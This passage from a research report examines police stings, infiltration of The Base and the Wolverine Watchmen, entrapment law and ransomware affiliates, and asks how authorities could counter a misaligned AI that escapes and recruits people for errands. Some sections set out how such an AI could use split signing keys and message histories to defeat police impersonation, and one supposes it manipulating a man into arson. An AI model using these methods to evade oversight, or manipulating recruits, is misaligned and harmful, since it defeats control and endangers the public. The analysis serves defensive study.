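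The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Howard Phillips* (Winchester Crown Court, 2025) describe how British officers then contacted Phillips and moved the conversation to an encrypted app. He had written to three governments, so he could not have known which of them was answering until the officers said they were Russian. On April 4 he left them a USB stick in London, on which he offered to collect Russian agents from any port, book their hotels, set up companies and travel anywhere on his British passport.

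On April 26 Phillips met "Sasha" and "Dima" in a hotel room at London Bridge, where hidden equipment recorded the conversation. They spoke with Russian accents and claimed to belong to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which Phillips had never heard of.

Phillips did test them in one way, by asking for money in advance as a gesture of goodwill. Dima gave him £500 in an envelope, and later another £1,000. The test would have exposed a fraudster with no money, but not the police. Phillips booked a hotel room and set up a phone for a supposed visitor from Russia. He also volunteered the home address and telephone number of Grant Shapps, then the defence secretary, whom he knew socially. Police arrested him on May 16.

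At his trial Phillips claimed he had known all along that the men were British officers, but the jury did not believe him. He had chased the men for payment and suggested that they say "mother" instead of Moscow to avoid attention, which was hard to reconcile with his claim. In November 2025 he received seven years in prison, the first sentence for a standalone offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service under the National Security Act 2023.

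### Why recruits believe it

Phillips and the three Americans all expected to deal with strangers. Someone who applies to join a secret organisation doesn't know how its officers normally talk or behave, so an impostor can get a lot wrong without anyone noticing. Phillips, for example, couldn't have caught a mistake about the SVR.

They also wanted the contact to be real. Phillips had written to politicians and film stars and sent out hundreds of CVs without success before two men in a hotel room took him seriously. When the men went quiet, he wrote to them again. Even the CIA officers handling Aleksandr Zhomov had been reluctant to press him, though they were supposed to check their agents.

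A recruit who had doubts would have struggled to resolve them. Phillips could have gone to the Russian embassy and asked whether anyone there knew Dima, but British officers might have been watching the door, and the embassy was unlikely to tell a stranger. Islamic State has no embassy where a supporter in Kansas could ask. Ghafoor dealt with two people, the informant and the undercover employee who took his cash, but the FBI controlled both. The informant also supplied the photograph of the grenade, so it proved nothing about who the informant was.

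### What a signature can prove

An AI could give its recruits a better way to check its messages by signing them. A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the sender keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. The sender's software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature, and the recruit's software checks it with the public key. The check fails if someone changes the message or signs with a different key. With a sound method, forging a signature without the private key would take far more computing power than anyone has.

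A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed that exact message. It links the message to earlier ones signed with the same key, but it doesn't reveal who has the key, which was what Phillips needed to know. Suppose Dima had given him a public key in April 2024. Every later message from Dima would have passed the check. If a real Russian officer had then written to Phillips, that message would have failed, and Phillips would have thought the officer was an impostor.

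A recruiter with an official presence could prove its identity at first contact. An embassy, for instance, could publish its public key on its website, and volunteers could use the key to check that a message came from the embassy. An AI in hiding has no official website, and recruits would have to question who ran any site that claimed to be the AI's.

Introductions don't solve the problem either. When al-Sudani introduced Mohamed Jalloh to an FBI informant, a signature would have confirmed that the introduction came from al-Sudani, but it would not have exposed the informant.

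Signatures are much more useful once a recruit has begun working for the real recruiter. If police then write from a new account and claim to be the same employer, their message will fail the signature check. Encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp already offer something similar, since they can warn users when a contact's key changes. But the warning only helps if the recruit takes it seriously. Even SOE's professionals ignored the warning in Huub Lauwers's messages, and someone earning $25 for an errand might assume the employer had bought a new phone.

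Signatures also fail if the authorities obtain the private key. Many programs store the key with the account and sign automatically, so whoever takes over the account can sign as its owner. An AI could divide the key among computers in several countries and require most of them to take part in each signature, which would force the authorities to seize several machines at about the same time. If the authorities copied the whole key without the AI noticing, recruits could receive contradictory orders with valid signatures and have no way to choose between them.

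### Would an AI be easier to impersonate than a person?

A human handler who meets recruits is hard to impersonate because they know the handler's face and voice and have shared memories. If an AI only sends text, another language model could copy its writing style from old messages. Recruits who don't know they work for a program would have little idea how their employer should behave. On RentAHuman, employers can change their display names, so a new name might not seem odd.

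Most of this is also true of human recruiters on Telegram. The reporters who posed as an Estonian knew no more about their recruiter than he knew about them. Whether the recruiter works at a distance seems to matter more than whether it is an AI.

The AI would have some advantages over a remote human recruiter. It could answer at any hour, so a recruit who received a strange order from a new account could check with the old one within seconds. It could also keep every message it had exchanged with each recruit. If a recruit asked about something from three months earlier, an officer posing as the AI without those messages would have to guess. And if a recruit reported finishing a job the AI had never assigned, the report would immediately reveal that someone else was giving orders.

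For these reasons, police who want to replace an AI already in touch with its recruits would probably have to cut it off from them first. Seizing the recruiter's channel is a realistic option, since police have already taken over the website of the ransomware gang LockBit, as a later section describes. Imitating the AI from a separate account might work for an hour or two, which could be long enough to get someone to hand over a parcel.

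The AI could make even that difficult by having its recruits use an app that checks signatures in the background. The recruits wouldn't need to know about the check. However, investigators who got a copy of the app could take it apart to see which computers it contacted.

Meeting the recruit before the AI does would be simpler but would achieve less. The officers who caught Bowie stopped someone who was allegedly willing to kill for the Islamic State, but she could tell them little about the group because she had no known ties to it. Officers could likewise use a fake job listing to find people willing to do illegal work, but this would remove only a few of the AI's hundreds of thousands of possible recruits and bring the officers no closer to finding it.

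### Can doubt put recruits off?

Stings might also deter people the police never contact, because anyone who has heard of them has a reason to wonder about the next anonymous employer. Let q be a recruit's estimate of the probability that the handler is a police officer. The recruit gains w if the handler is genuine and loses F if not. Ignoring the risk of getting caught in some other way, the job is worth taking only if (1 − q)w > qF, or equivalently q < w/(w + F). Suppose a crime pays $1,000 and the recruit would pay $100,000 to stay out of prison. A 1% suspicion should then be enough to put the recruit off.

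Few of the people in these cases seem to have weighed the risk like this. The FBI had been announcing stings against Islamic State supporters for about ten years when Ghafoor handed over his envelope. Other people may have read the announcements and stayed away, but they would not appear in the court records.

Judging by George Washington University's totals, American prosecutors charged about three people a month up to May 2017, about two a month over the next three years and about one a month in the three years after that. Greenberg told PBS that law enforcement had sent "a very clear message: don't go there". But she also mentioned local programmes against extremism and news of what had happened to people who joined the Islamic State abroad. The group lost nearly all its territory in the same period, which must have made it less attractive. The fall in prosecutions is therefore weak evidence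 that fear of false handlers deters anyone.

British police used Phillips's case as a warning. In Counter Terrorism Policing's *An Essex man who offered himself as a spy*, Commander Dominic Murphy told would-be helpers of Russia to expect long prison sentences and little or no money. He could also have warned them that the supposed Russian who answers their letter may be working for Britain. That might discourage more people, because it would make them doubt the contact as well as the pay.

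Doubt would have no such effect on people who think their work is legal. Someone paid $25 to photograph a building has little to fear if the employer turns out to be a police officer, so F is close to zero and even a strong suspicion wouldn't matter. Most of an AI's recruits might be in this position. But an employee asked to plug an unknown device into a company's computer could lose their job and perhaps spend years in prison, so they would have much more reason to worry about who was asking.

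## How did informants enter militias and neo-Nazi groups that organised online?

Joining a real organisation is harder than pretending to be one, as the officers in the last section did, because its members decide whom to let in. The Base, a neo-Nazi group that the American Rinaldo Nazzaro founded in 2018, put applicants through several rounds of questions, but in the summer of 2019 it let in an undercover FBI officer and a newspaper reporter. The following year, the main informant in the case over a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan got past a militia's questions without lying, because he wasn't yet an informant when he answered them.

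### How The Base screened applicants

Members of The Base follow accelerationism, the idea that Western society will collapse and that violence can make this happen sooner. They plan to found a white state afterwards. The group advertised an email address on posters and social media to find strangers who agreed.

Anyone who wrote in received a questionnaire, which Payne and Shephard (2025) reproduce in *How I Went Undercover to Expose America's Nazis*. It asked for age, sex, race, region, military experience, fitness, scientific or engineering training, and past membership of other groups. Applicants could give a false name. According to ABC's *The Base Tapes*, which covers recruitment in Australia, recruiters kept written records before the first phone call and also asked whether applicants had read *Mein Kampf*.

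The next stage was a voice call on Wire, an encrypted messaging app. Nazzaro led it under an alias while other members listened and asked questions. They then discussed the applicant among themselves and replied within 24 hours. At least one applicant also had to meet a member in person before he could enter the group's private chat room.

The leaders also considered what an applicant could contribute. Vice's *A Proud Boys Lawyer Wanted to Be a Nazi Terrorist* reports that they worried a man in his thirties wouldn't fit in with much younger members, but the prospect of weapons and a new training property outweighed their doubts. Vice's *Inside How a Terror Group Recruited Budding Neo-Nazis* describes a surge of applicants in autumn 2019, when members sometimes spent hours a day on emails and vetting.

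### An officer and a reporter

Scott Payne, the FBI officer, created his online persona in one evening at a hotel with help from a colleague. He posted Nazi images on Facebook to get himself banned, since neo-Nazis could treat a ban as a badge of honour. Facebook took no action at first. Another colleague pointed out that his account had no friends, and Facebook banned him after he added some. He emailed The Base on July 15, 2019, and the group invited him to join less than two weeks later.

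Before the call, Payne skimmed *Siege*, a neo-Nazi book that the group treated as its guide, for passages he could claim to admire. Otherwise he stayed close to the truth. He had spent time with bikers and the Ku Klux Klan, though he left out that he was undercover. He took the call in his truck in an empty car park in case someone asked him to turn on his camera. Nazzaro did much of the talking. Another member asked whether the group should send "useful idiots" on suicide missions, and Payne laughed and said he hoped the group didn't have many.

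Ryan Thorpe, a reporter at the Winnipeg Free Press, passed the same tests that summer, as he told Martin in *The journalist who infiltrated The Base*. He applied as "Mark" and kept most other details true so that he wouldn't forget them. During the call he had pages of talking points and quotations from *Siege* on his desk. He learned only moments before the call that six to eight other members would be listening.

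Thorpe then had to meet a recruiter in a park. He was afraid the man might search him, so he left his wallet and recorder at home and said he had jogged there. About ten minutes in, the recruiter suggested they use their real first names. His was Patrik, and he revealed he was a combat engineer in the Canadian forces. Thorpe got into the chat room and stayed for about two weeks, taking screenshots of messages before they were automatically deleted. He kept making excuses to avoid weapons training, knowing that too many would give him away.

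The questionnaire and the call mainly tested whether an applicant had prepared. Asking for real names would have let the group check applicants' histories, but it would also have put off some genuine extremists, who don't like giving their names to strangers.

The screening also exposed the recruiters, because each interview gave another person a chance to learn something about them. Thorpe recorded Nazzaro for about an hour, and the recruiter told Thorpe enough for a source in the army to identify the recruiter as Patrik Mathews. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, later released a podcast based on 83 hours of secret recordings from what it calls the group's "Vetting Room".

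We can't tell from these two cases what share of infiltrators the screening caught. The Base may have turned others away, and an officer who failed the interview would be less likely to write a book about the attempt.

### The arrests, and what survived them

Thorpe's newspaper named Mathews in August 2019. Canadian police raided his home, and he fled across the border and hid for months in Georgia, the state where Payne had met members of the group. In January 2020 the FBI arrested Mathews and two Americans, Brian Lemley and William Bilbrough. According to National Observer (2020), the most serious charges accused Mathews and Lemley of building a machine gun and collecting hundreds of rounds of ammunition, which they allegedly planned to take to a gun rally in Virginia. Mathews received nine years in prison, according to the Canadian Association of Journalists' *The RCMP kept an investigative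 journalist in the dark* (2022), which protested that Canadian police had not told Thorpe about a plot to kill him.

By the middle of that month the FBI had arrested seven people, including two cell leaders. Vice's *Inside a Neo-Nazi Terror Cell as It Reckons With FBI Arrests* describes a secret call on which the remaining leaders talked about closing the group or changing its name. The group had prepared for infiltration to some extent. Its cells mostly planned crimes separately so that everyone else could deny involvement, according to an FBI affidavit quoted by Good Morning America. Nazzaro had told Payne on their call that everything the group did was legal, as a careful leader would if he thought an officer might be listening.

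The arrests badly damaged the American group, but Nazzaro was in Russia, and The Base is active again. In February 2025 someone with an American accent, apparently a new leader, released an audio message about its plans, according to The Guardian. Spanish police later arrested three people in a cell whose leader had allegedly been in direct contact with Nazzaro (TRT World, *Spanish police break up violent white supremacist terror cell*). By September 2026 Spain's National Court was prosecuting the cell (Albin, 2026, *Persecución a judíos, 'antifas' y afroamericanos*). The European Union has also banned Nazzaro from entering and frozen any assets he has there (Adnkronos, *Ue sanziona Rinaldo Nazzaro*).

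Other groups have copied at least part of the method. In September 2026 Italian police searched the homes of 17 people, 14 of them minors, who belonged to online neo-Nazi groups. One group shared propaganda linked to The Base and made recruits fill in an application form on Telegram. Ynet's *Italy raids neo-Nazi network over synagogue attack plot* reports that the case grew out of long monitoring of such groups and doesn't mention an informant or undercover officer. The form would not have kept police out if they could already read the group's chat.

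### The plot against Gretchen Whitmer

Dan Chappel, an Iraq veteran who drove a truck for the US Postal Service, joined the Wolverine Watchmen, a Michigan militia, in early 2020 after Facebook suggested the group. He wanted to keep up his shooting skills. In FOX 47 News' *Undercover informant Big Dan Chappel takes the stand*, he compares joining to a job interview with unknown interviewers. In the group's private chat, he saw members discuss killing police officers, so he went to law enforcement. The FBI gave him recording devices and sent him back.

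Chappel rose to second in command, or "XO" (executive officer), of the Watchmen, according to Michigan Public (2022). His position also gave him access to Adam Fox, whom prosecutors called a leader of the kidnapping plot. Fox wasn't a Watchman, but The Gander's *Jury hears from key informant in Whitmer kidnapping plot* (2022) reports that the militia became his ally. Chappel grew close to Fox and recorded hours of conversation, including on trips to scout Whitmer's holiday home and a nearby bridge. Press Herald's *Informant gives key details about plot against Michigan governor* (2022) reports that the plotters hoped to act before the 2020 election because they thought Whitmer might join Joe Biden's administration and get more security.

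At least two FBI officers also had roles in the case. One, whom the plotters knew as "Red", dealt with them over explosives, which prosecutors said they wanted to blow up the bridge. Another, Mark Schweers, told the jury that the officers and informants knew about one another. He also testified that FBI sources outnumbered defendants at some meetings, according to WXYZ's *FBI informant Big Dan testifies in day 5 of governor kidnapping plot*. This admission is good evidence because it helped the defence, though he was a government witness.

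The total number of informants is less certain. Buckley's *Court Overturns Gretchen Whitmer Kidnapping Plot Convictions* reports at least 12 FBI informants and attributes this to details that emerged in court, but doesn't name a document. If the figure is right, and all 12 were inside the same network as the 14 men the authorities arrested, informants would have made up 46% of the group (12 out of 26). The share was probably lower, because an informant can assist an investigation without joining the group, and the network also had members who were never charged.

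The defence argued that the FBI's people had driven the plot. (A later section considers how courts decide whether the state has induced a crime.) WHYY's *Key informant defends role during Del. man's trial in Whitmer kidnap plot* reports that defence lawyers also challenged Chappel over the more than $50,000 in cash he had received. In the state case, a lawyer raised his brain injury and poor memory. Chappel replied that his job had been "to maintain access for the FBI", not to remember dates, according to Bridge Michigan. These challenges to Chappel must have made the recordings more important.

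The prosecutions were less successful than the investigation. In April 2022 a federal jury acquitted two of four defendants and couldn't reach a verdict on Fox and Barry Croft. A second jury convicted both men that August, and Fox is serving 16 years. A state court convicted three members of the Watchmen, Joe Morrison, Pete Musico and Paul Bellar, of supporting terrorism. In all, juries acquitted five of the 14 men.

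The Michigan Court of Appeals then overturned the three state convictions. In June 2026 it ruled 3–0 for Morrison, holding that kidnapping isn't the kind of violent felony that the state's terrorism law requires (Associated Press, *Court Throws Out Conviction of Man's Secondary Role*, 2026). In July a different panel considered itself bound by that ruling and applied it to Musico and Bellar (Associated Press, *Appeals Court Tosses Two More Convictions in 2020 Plot*, 2026). The state's attorney general wants the Michigan Supreme Court to reverse both decisions. Both were based on the wording of the law, so they don't reflect badly on the informants.

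### A contact on Telegram

The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2024) describes a slower way into the circle around the Terrorgram Collective, an accelerationist network on Telegram. Andrew Takhistov, a teenager from New Jersey, had been posting in neo-Nazi channels for about a year when an undercover law enforcement employee began writing to him in January 2024. In March they went to a white nationalist protest together, and Takhistov suggested meeting to discuss future actions. In June he put the employee in a private group with just the two of them, where he shared hundreds of files. He also sent a Terrorgram publication that he claimed to have helped produce.

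Takhistov allegedly asked the employee to sabotage an electrical substation while Takhistov was away fighting in Ukraine, and to send him a news article as proof. The police couldn't easily have passed that test without staging an attack and getting a newspaper to report it. They arrested him in July as he was about to leave, so they didn't have to.

The complaint describes how an officer got close to one man, but not how investigators found Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, whom prosecutors describe as Terrorgram's leaders. Both were arrested that September. Humber was later sentenced to 30 years in prison, while Allison has pleaded not guilty and his case continues, according to GNET. Leaders can also mistake an undercover investigator for an ally, as Takhistov did. The head of another violent network, the Maniac Murder Cult, asked an undercover FBI employee to carry out attacks in New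 York and was sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to the Justice Department.

### Officers and members who turn

| Who got in | How | What he had to pass | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, The Base | FBI officer with a false identity | Questionnaire and group call | Seven arrests by mid-January 2020 |
| Thorpe, The Base | Reporter with a false identity | Questionnaire, group call and a meeting | Public exposure of Mathews |
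| Chappel, Wolverine Watchmen | Genuine member who turned | Questions online, before he was an informant | 14 arrests, with help from officers and other informants |
| Undercover employee, Takhistov case | Messages, then meetings | About six months of acquaintance | One arrest |

Chappel probably did more than any of the officers. The officers had to know where to look. Vice had exposed The Base in 2018, and Takhistov had spent a year advertising his views, whereas Chappel could warn the FBI about a private conversation he had read as a member. He also had an honest reason for joining and real skills to offer, so he could rise in the militia without a false history. But the FBI may have had other leads to Fox, and nobody can say how far it would have got without the officers.

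Officers are also trained witnesses, and the defence can't accuse them of informing for cash. They can offer things ordinary members don't have, as "Red" did. But Payne had to pretend to be someone else from his first email, which gave The Base a chance to catch him before he learned anything.

No test at entry can catch someone who decides to inform only after joining. Chappel testified that he had no intention of informing when he joined. The defence questioned his motives, but if his account is true, even a perfect lie detector would have correctly passed him.

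This limits what screening can do. Let p₀ be the share of members who are plants when they join, and r the share of genuine members who later turn. The combined share is then p = p₀ + (1 − p₀)r. Even if the entry test is perfect and p₀ is zero, p still equals r.

In the invented example in the first section, a test reduced the share of plants among recruits from 5% to about 2.6%. Suppose that a share r of the genuine recruits later go to the police, and that r is 2%. The chance of at least one informant of either kind among 30 recruits is then about 88% without the test and 75% with it. Even with a perfect test, it is 45%. Nobody knows r for any of these groups, and it surely depends on what members see after they join.

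A recruiter could test people again later, or try to hide anything that might lead them to become informants. The Watchmen did the opposite by letting a new member read about killing police. An AI that gave each recruit one harmless-looking errand would give most of them no reason to call anyone, but those who became suspicious would have little loyalty to stop them from calling. Authorities could raise r by telling people who do such errands what to look out for and whom to call.

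## Do stings catch dangerous people or create them?

Defence lawyers in the Whitmer case argued that the FBI's own people had driven the kidnapping plot. This claim is called entrapment, meaning that the state induced a crime the accused would not otherwise have committed. American, English and European judges all object to entrapment, but they apply different tests and offer different remedies.

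### The American defence

The US Supreme Court first recognised entrapment in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). During Prohibition, an undercover agent posing as a tourist talked with Sorrells about their service in the First World War and kept asking him for whisky until he fetched some. The Court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider entrapment. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant met Sherman at a doctor's office where Sherman was being treated for drug addiction. The informant claimed his own treatment wasn't working and begged for drugs until Sherman gave in. The Court threw out the conviction.

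Both decisions depended on the accused's predisposition, meaning whether he was already willing to commit the crime. Lawyers call this the subjective test. A minority of justices preferred an objective test, which ignores what the accused was like and examines the state's conduct. Chan Robles' *Entrapment* explains that the issue under this test is whether the government's methods created a substantial risk that the person tempted would offend. Some states, including Michigan, use a version of the objective test.

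The outcome of *United States v. Russell* (1973) depended on which entrapment test the Court applied. An undercover agent had supplied a hard-to-get chemical needed to make methamphetamine. Five justices upheld Russell's conviction because he was already willing to make the drug. Justice Stewart dissented because he thought the Court should judge the agent's conduct instead.

The predisposition test can still protect people, as the US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) showed. Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines of nude photographs of boys from a bookshop, which was legal at the time. Congress then banned receiving sexually explicit pictures of children by post, and inspectors found his name on the bookshop's mailing list. Over the next 26 months, two agencies wrote to him as five invented organisations and a pen pal. Several letters presented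 such material as a matter of free expression. One invented company asked him to sign a statement that he wasn't a law enforcement officer. He ordered an illegal magazine, and officials arrested him after delivering a photocopy of it.

The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. It held that prosecutors must prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that the accused was disposed to commit the crime before officials first approached him. His earlier order showed at most a general inclination, and he could have acted on much of it legally. But the Court added that promptly accepting a simple offer shows predisposition, so the defence is of little use in an ordinary sting.

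Terrorism prosecutors often look for predisposition in what a suspect posted online before the sting. Aziz (2023), who built a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021, objects that this treats offensive but lawful speech as proof of willingness to commit a crime. *Jacobson* gives her argument some support, because praising the Islamic State also shows a general inclination, and most people who do it presumably never attack anyone. A post that names a target or asks for a weapon is much better evidence of predisposition.

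### English and European courts

In England entrapment is not a defence, because someone who commits a crime at a police officer's suggestion has still done the act and intended it. The House of Lords' *R v Looseley* (2001) recalls an earlier judge's remark that when Eve blamed the serpent, she had at most a plea for a lighter sentence. However, a judge can stop the prosecution, because a court should not help the state punish a crime the state created.

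English courts ask whether officers did no more than offer an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit the crime. Lord Nicholls gave the example of an officer who badgers a vulnerable addict for drugs, offering more and more money until the addict supplies some. Prosecuting the addict would be objectionable because the addict might never have supplied anyone otherwise. Looseley had agreed a price with an undercover officer and sold him heroin three times, according to the Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers*, and he lost his appeal.

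In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man who had fetched heroin for two plain-clothes officers had been tried unfairly. The authorities had no good reason to suspect him of dealing, no judge had supervised the operation, and nothing suggested that he would have committed the crime without the officers. The court said officers should investigate in an "essentially passive manner", which would rule out most stings if read literally.

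English judges don't read the European rule on entrapment literally. In 2016 Haroon Syed, a London teenager, wrote to "Abu Yusuf", a persona played by MI5 officers, and asked him to get "the gear". According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ali Syed, R. v* (2018), Syed wanted a machine gun and a suicide vest, and later a bomb packed with nails. When Abu Yusuf said the bomb would cost money, Syed applied for a loan of about £5,000, which the bank refused, and eventually handed over £150. He searched for crowded places in London on his own. The court found that he had pursued the officers rather than being pursued by them, and it saw no real difference between the English and European rules except perhaps over who has the burden of proof.

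| | American federal courts | English courts | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Was the accused already disposed to commit the crime? | Did officers offer more than an unexceptional opportunity? | Did officers incite a crime that would not otherwise have happened? |
| Who has the burden of proof | The prosecution | The accused | The prosecution, unless the claim is wholly improbable |
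| Result of a successful claim | Acquittal | The judge stops the case | A ruling that the trial was unfair |

In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a defendant was entrapped, and the defendant may claim entrapment while also denying the crime, according to the US Department of Justice's *646. Recent Entrapment Cases*. Jurors who have just seen a video of the accused with a bomb may not be receptive to either argument.

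### The charge that the FBI manufactures plots

Human Rights Watch concluded in 2014 that FBI operations, mainly against American Muslims, had "created terrorists out of law-abiding individuals". Norris (2019), who quotes this, adds that the entrapment defence has usually failed in terrorism cases. But *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) finds that entrapment claims have contributed to hung juries, unexpectedly light sentences and a few acquittals.

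The journalist Trevor Aaronson examined 158 people charged after FBI stings in the decade after the September 2001 attacks. He found that 49 (31%) had joined plots instigated by someone the FBI controlled, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, coded 580 prosecutions. An informant or undercover agent took part in 317 (55%), and most of those showed signs of entrapment.

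A sign of entrapment doesn't prove that a suspect was entrapped. The researchers looked for facts that could support the defence, and any sting that works will include some of them. An informant who supplies a fake bomb makes the crime easier, but he also keeps the suspect from finding a real one. Aaronson's narrower figure is probably the better guide to how many plots began with the FBI, although it depends on his judgement of who instigated each plot.

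Critics of stings most often cite the Newburgh Four, poor men from a small city north of New York. In 2008 James Cromitie met Shahed Hussain, an FBI informant posing as a wealthy member of a Pakistani terrorist group. Cromitie talked about violence but did nothing for months, and for several weeks he avoided Hussain. He came back in April 2009 after losing his job. Hussain had offered him as much as $250,000. Cromitie brought in three other men, and in May they left what they thought were bombs outside two synagogues in the Bronx. The FBI had built the bombs, which could not explode, and provided a useless missile that the men planned to fire at military aircraft.

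A jury rejected the entrapment defence in 2010. Judge Colleen McMahon sentenced each man to 25 years, the minimum for the missile charge, and remarked that only the government could have made a terrorist out of Cromitie. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2013, although one of the three judges thought Cromitie had been entrapped. In July 2023 McMahon ordered the release of the other three men, Onta Williams, David Williams and Laguerre Payen, and wrote that the real lead conspirator was the United States. She ordered Cromitie's release in January 2024. Her orders shortened the sentences but did not overturn the convictions.

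The four men had still put what they believed were bombs outside synagogues, so calling them harmless would be odd. But a real terrorist was very unlikely to come to Newburgh and offer them $250,000 and a missile.

### Would they have found a real recruiter?

Defenders of stings reply that people like these would eventually have met someone with a real bomb. This is clearly right for some of them. Emanuel Lutchman had found a real Islamic State planner, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, who told him to attack on New Year's Eve.

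Syed may have found the same planner. He told Abu Yusuf that he had got his contact details from "Abu Isa", and al-Sudani called himself Abu Isa al-Amriki. The Pentagon said it killed al-Sudani in an air strike on April 22, 2016, and the next day Syed told Abu Yusuf that Abu Isa had been struck and injured. The judgment doesn't identify Abu Isa, and the name is common. Syed's lawyers argued that Abu Isa and two others had groomed him online before passing him to the officers, and the prosecution never disclosed what happened before his first message to Abu Yusuf.

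Someone who finds a recruiter may still be unable to carry out an attack. Lutchman's only accomplices were the informants who paid for his supplies. Without them, he might have gone ahead alone with a kitchen knife or given up. Syed couldn't make a bomb or afford to buy one.

Court records help most when they show who first proposed the crime, who chose the target and who kept the conversation going. Syed's messages show fairly clearly that he took the lead, at least from April 13, 2016, while Cromitie's weeks of avoiding Hussain suggest that Hussain was pushing him. Contact with a real recruiter, or buying materials before any informant or undercover officer arrived, would be stronger evidence that a suspect was already dangerous.

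But records of individual cases can't show what share of convicted people would otherwise have attacked someone. That share depends on how tempting the offer was. Suppose the FBI approaches 10,000 people who have praised the Islamic State, 100 of whom would otherwise attack someone, and 90 of those 100 accept the offer. If the offer is modest and only 0.1% of the other 9,900 accept it, that adds about 10 people, and 90% of those arrested are dangerous. If the offer includes a lot of money and 5% of the others accept, that adds 495 people, and only about 15% are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a court that cares only about predisposition should look at the inducement, since accepting a modest offer is much stronger evidence of predisposition than accepting $250,000.

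To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would need to know how many people refused each kind of offer. They would also need to follow similar people who were never approached by an informant and count how many turned violent. The FBI presumably has much of this information. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk want the entrapment defence to depend on how likely the accused realistically was to offend without the government's prompting. Juries could judge that better if they had such figures. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk would also require officials to have reasonable suspicion before inducing anyone.

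### What if an AI does the persuading?

Suppose a misaligned AI spends months persuading a lonely man to burn down a warehouse. He would probably have no entrapment claim, though he might have a good one if a police officer had persuaded him. The jury in Jacobson's case heard that entrapment meant inducement by "law-enforcement officers or their agents", and an AI acting for itself is neither.

English law leaves slightly more room to stop a prosecution when a private citizen runs the sting. In *R v TL* (2018), the head of a private group called Predator Hunters had posed online as a 14-year-old girl, and a man had arranged to meet "her" for sex. The trial judge stopped the case because he thought the rule against entrapment should apply to private citizens as it does to police. The Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered a new trial. Its judges accepted that private misconduct could in theory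 be gross enough to stop a prosecution, but knew of no reported case where it had been. The European Court of Human Rights had earlier rejected a complaint from a man who said an undercover journalist had induced him to buy drugs.

The AI's recruits would have other defences. Someone who delivers a parcel without knowing what is in it usually lacks the intent that a serious crime requires, which would cover many people doing $25 errands. Someone the AI had threatened might plead duress. A judge could also give a lighter sentence to someone the AI had manipulated.

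The rules on entrapment would apply if the AI belonged to the police and was trying to catch offenders. It is harder to say whether they would apply if a government was only testing the AI, and it escaped and recruited people on its own. In *Looseley*, Lord Hoffmann described entrapment as causing someone to commit an offence "in order that he should be prosecuted", and nobody would have had that purpose if the AI had escaped.

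Police who took over a misaligned AI's account would be dealing with recruits the AI had already persuaded. Under *Jacobson*, predisposition depends on the recruit's state of mind before the government's first approach, so willingness that the AI had created could count. This seems hard on the recruit, but it would let officers collect evidence of a crime already under way. They would have trouble proving predisposition if they then asked for something worse, because agreeing to photograph a warehouse does not show that someone was willing to burn it down.

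A fake job listing raises a different problem, because police would be testing strangers. English judges object to random "virtue-testing", but they let officers target a place where the officers reasonably suspect crime. The Court of Appeal said in Syed's case that the place can be a website. Mehta and Deshkumar judged about a sixth of RentAHuman's February listings abusive, which might be enough for reasonable suspicion. Police would be wise to offer about what real requesters paid, because offering $10,000 to people used to $25 would be much like badgering the addict in Lord Nicholls's example.

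### What stings do to the statistics

A plot started by an informant always contains an informant, so counting such plots makes infiltration look more successful than it was. George Washington University found that 58% of people charged in Islamic State cases up to 2020 had dealt with an informant or undercover officer. If Aaronson's 31% applied to that group, about 18 of every 100 people charged would have been in plots the FBI instigated. Excluding those 18 would lower the share from 58% to 49% (40 of 82). Aaronson studied an earlier period and mostly different groups, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

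Hussain's case is even less useful for judging whether plants can get past a recruiter, because he was the recruiter. His success shows that an impostor can attract recruits, but it is no evidence that a plant could fool an AI that was checking its applicants. The eight American plots involving Islamic State planners are much better evidence, because each had a real recruiter whom a plant could deceive. But Lutchman's plot might have come to nothing without the informants, and leaving it out reduces the share of plots with a plant from five in eight to four in seven.

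Manufactured plots also inflate the number of attacks the authorities appear to have prevented. If an informant proposes a bombing and the FBI supplies a bomb that can't explode, the arrest counts as a foiled attack, even though the suspect might never have attempted one otherwise.

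## How did police get inside ransomware gangs?

Ransomware is malicious software that scrambles the files on a victim's computers. The criminals then offer to sell the victim a decryption key, which restores the files. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a website, called a leak site, if the victim refuses to pay. Police got inside a gang called Hive in 2022, and by February 2024 they were inside LockBit, the largest gang at the time. In both cases, they got into the computers that the whole gang shared.

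### Strangers on commission

LockBit used an affiliate model. A small core group wrote the software and ran a control panel, a private website for the affiliates, who broke into companies on their own. According to Trellix, affiliates used the panel to produce a copy of the ransomware for each victim and to negotiate the ransom. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) traced a set of payments and found that the core group kept 19% to 20% of each ransom. The rest probably went to the affiliate.

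Ransomware gangs are the closest criminal parallel to an AI with many anonymous workers, because affiliates never had to meet the core group or one another. But affiliates know they are committing crimes, and they have skills that someone who photographs buildings for $25 doesn't need.

The gangs vetted applicants loosely, mainly by asking for money or a reputation. KillSec, a gang that police raided in September 2026, wanted either a good name on a criminal forum or a $1,000 deposit, according to TechRadar's *Police take down dangerous KillSec ransomware gang*. LockBit's affiliates paid thousands to join before 2024, and by 2025 LockBit was offering a cheaper entry for $777. A fee keeps out people who are merely curious, but a police force can easily pay it. (Howard Phillips's request for cash in advance failed to expose the British officers for the same reason.)

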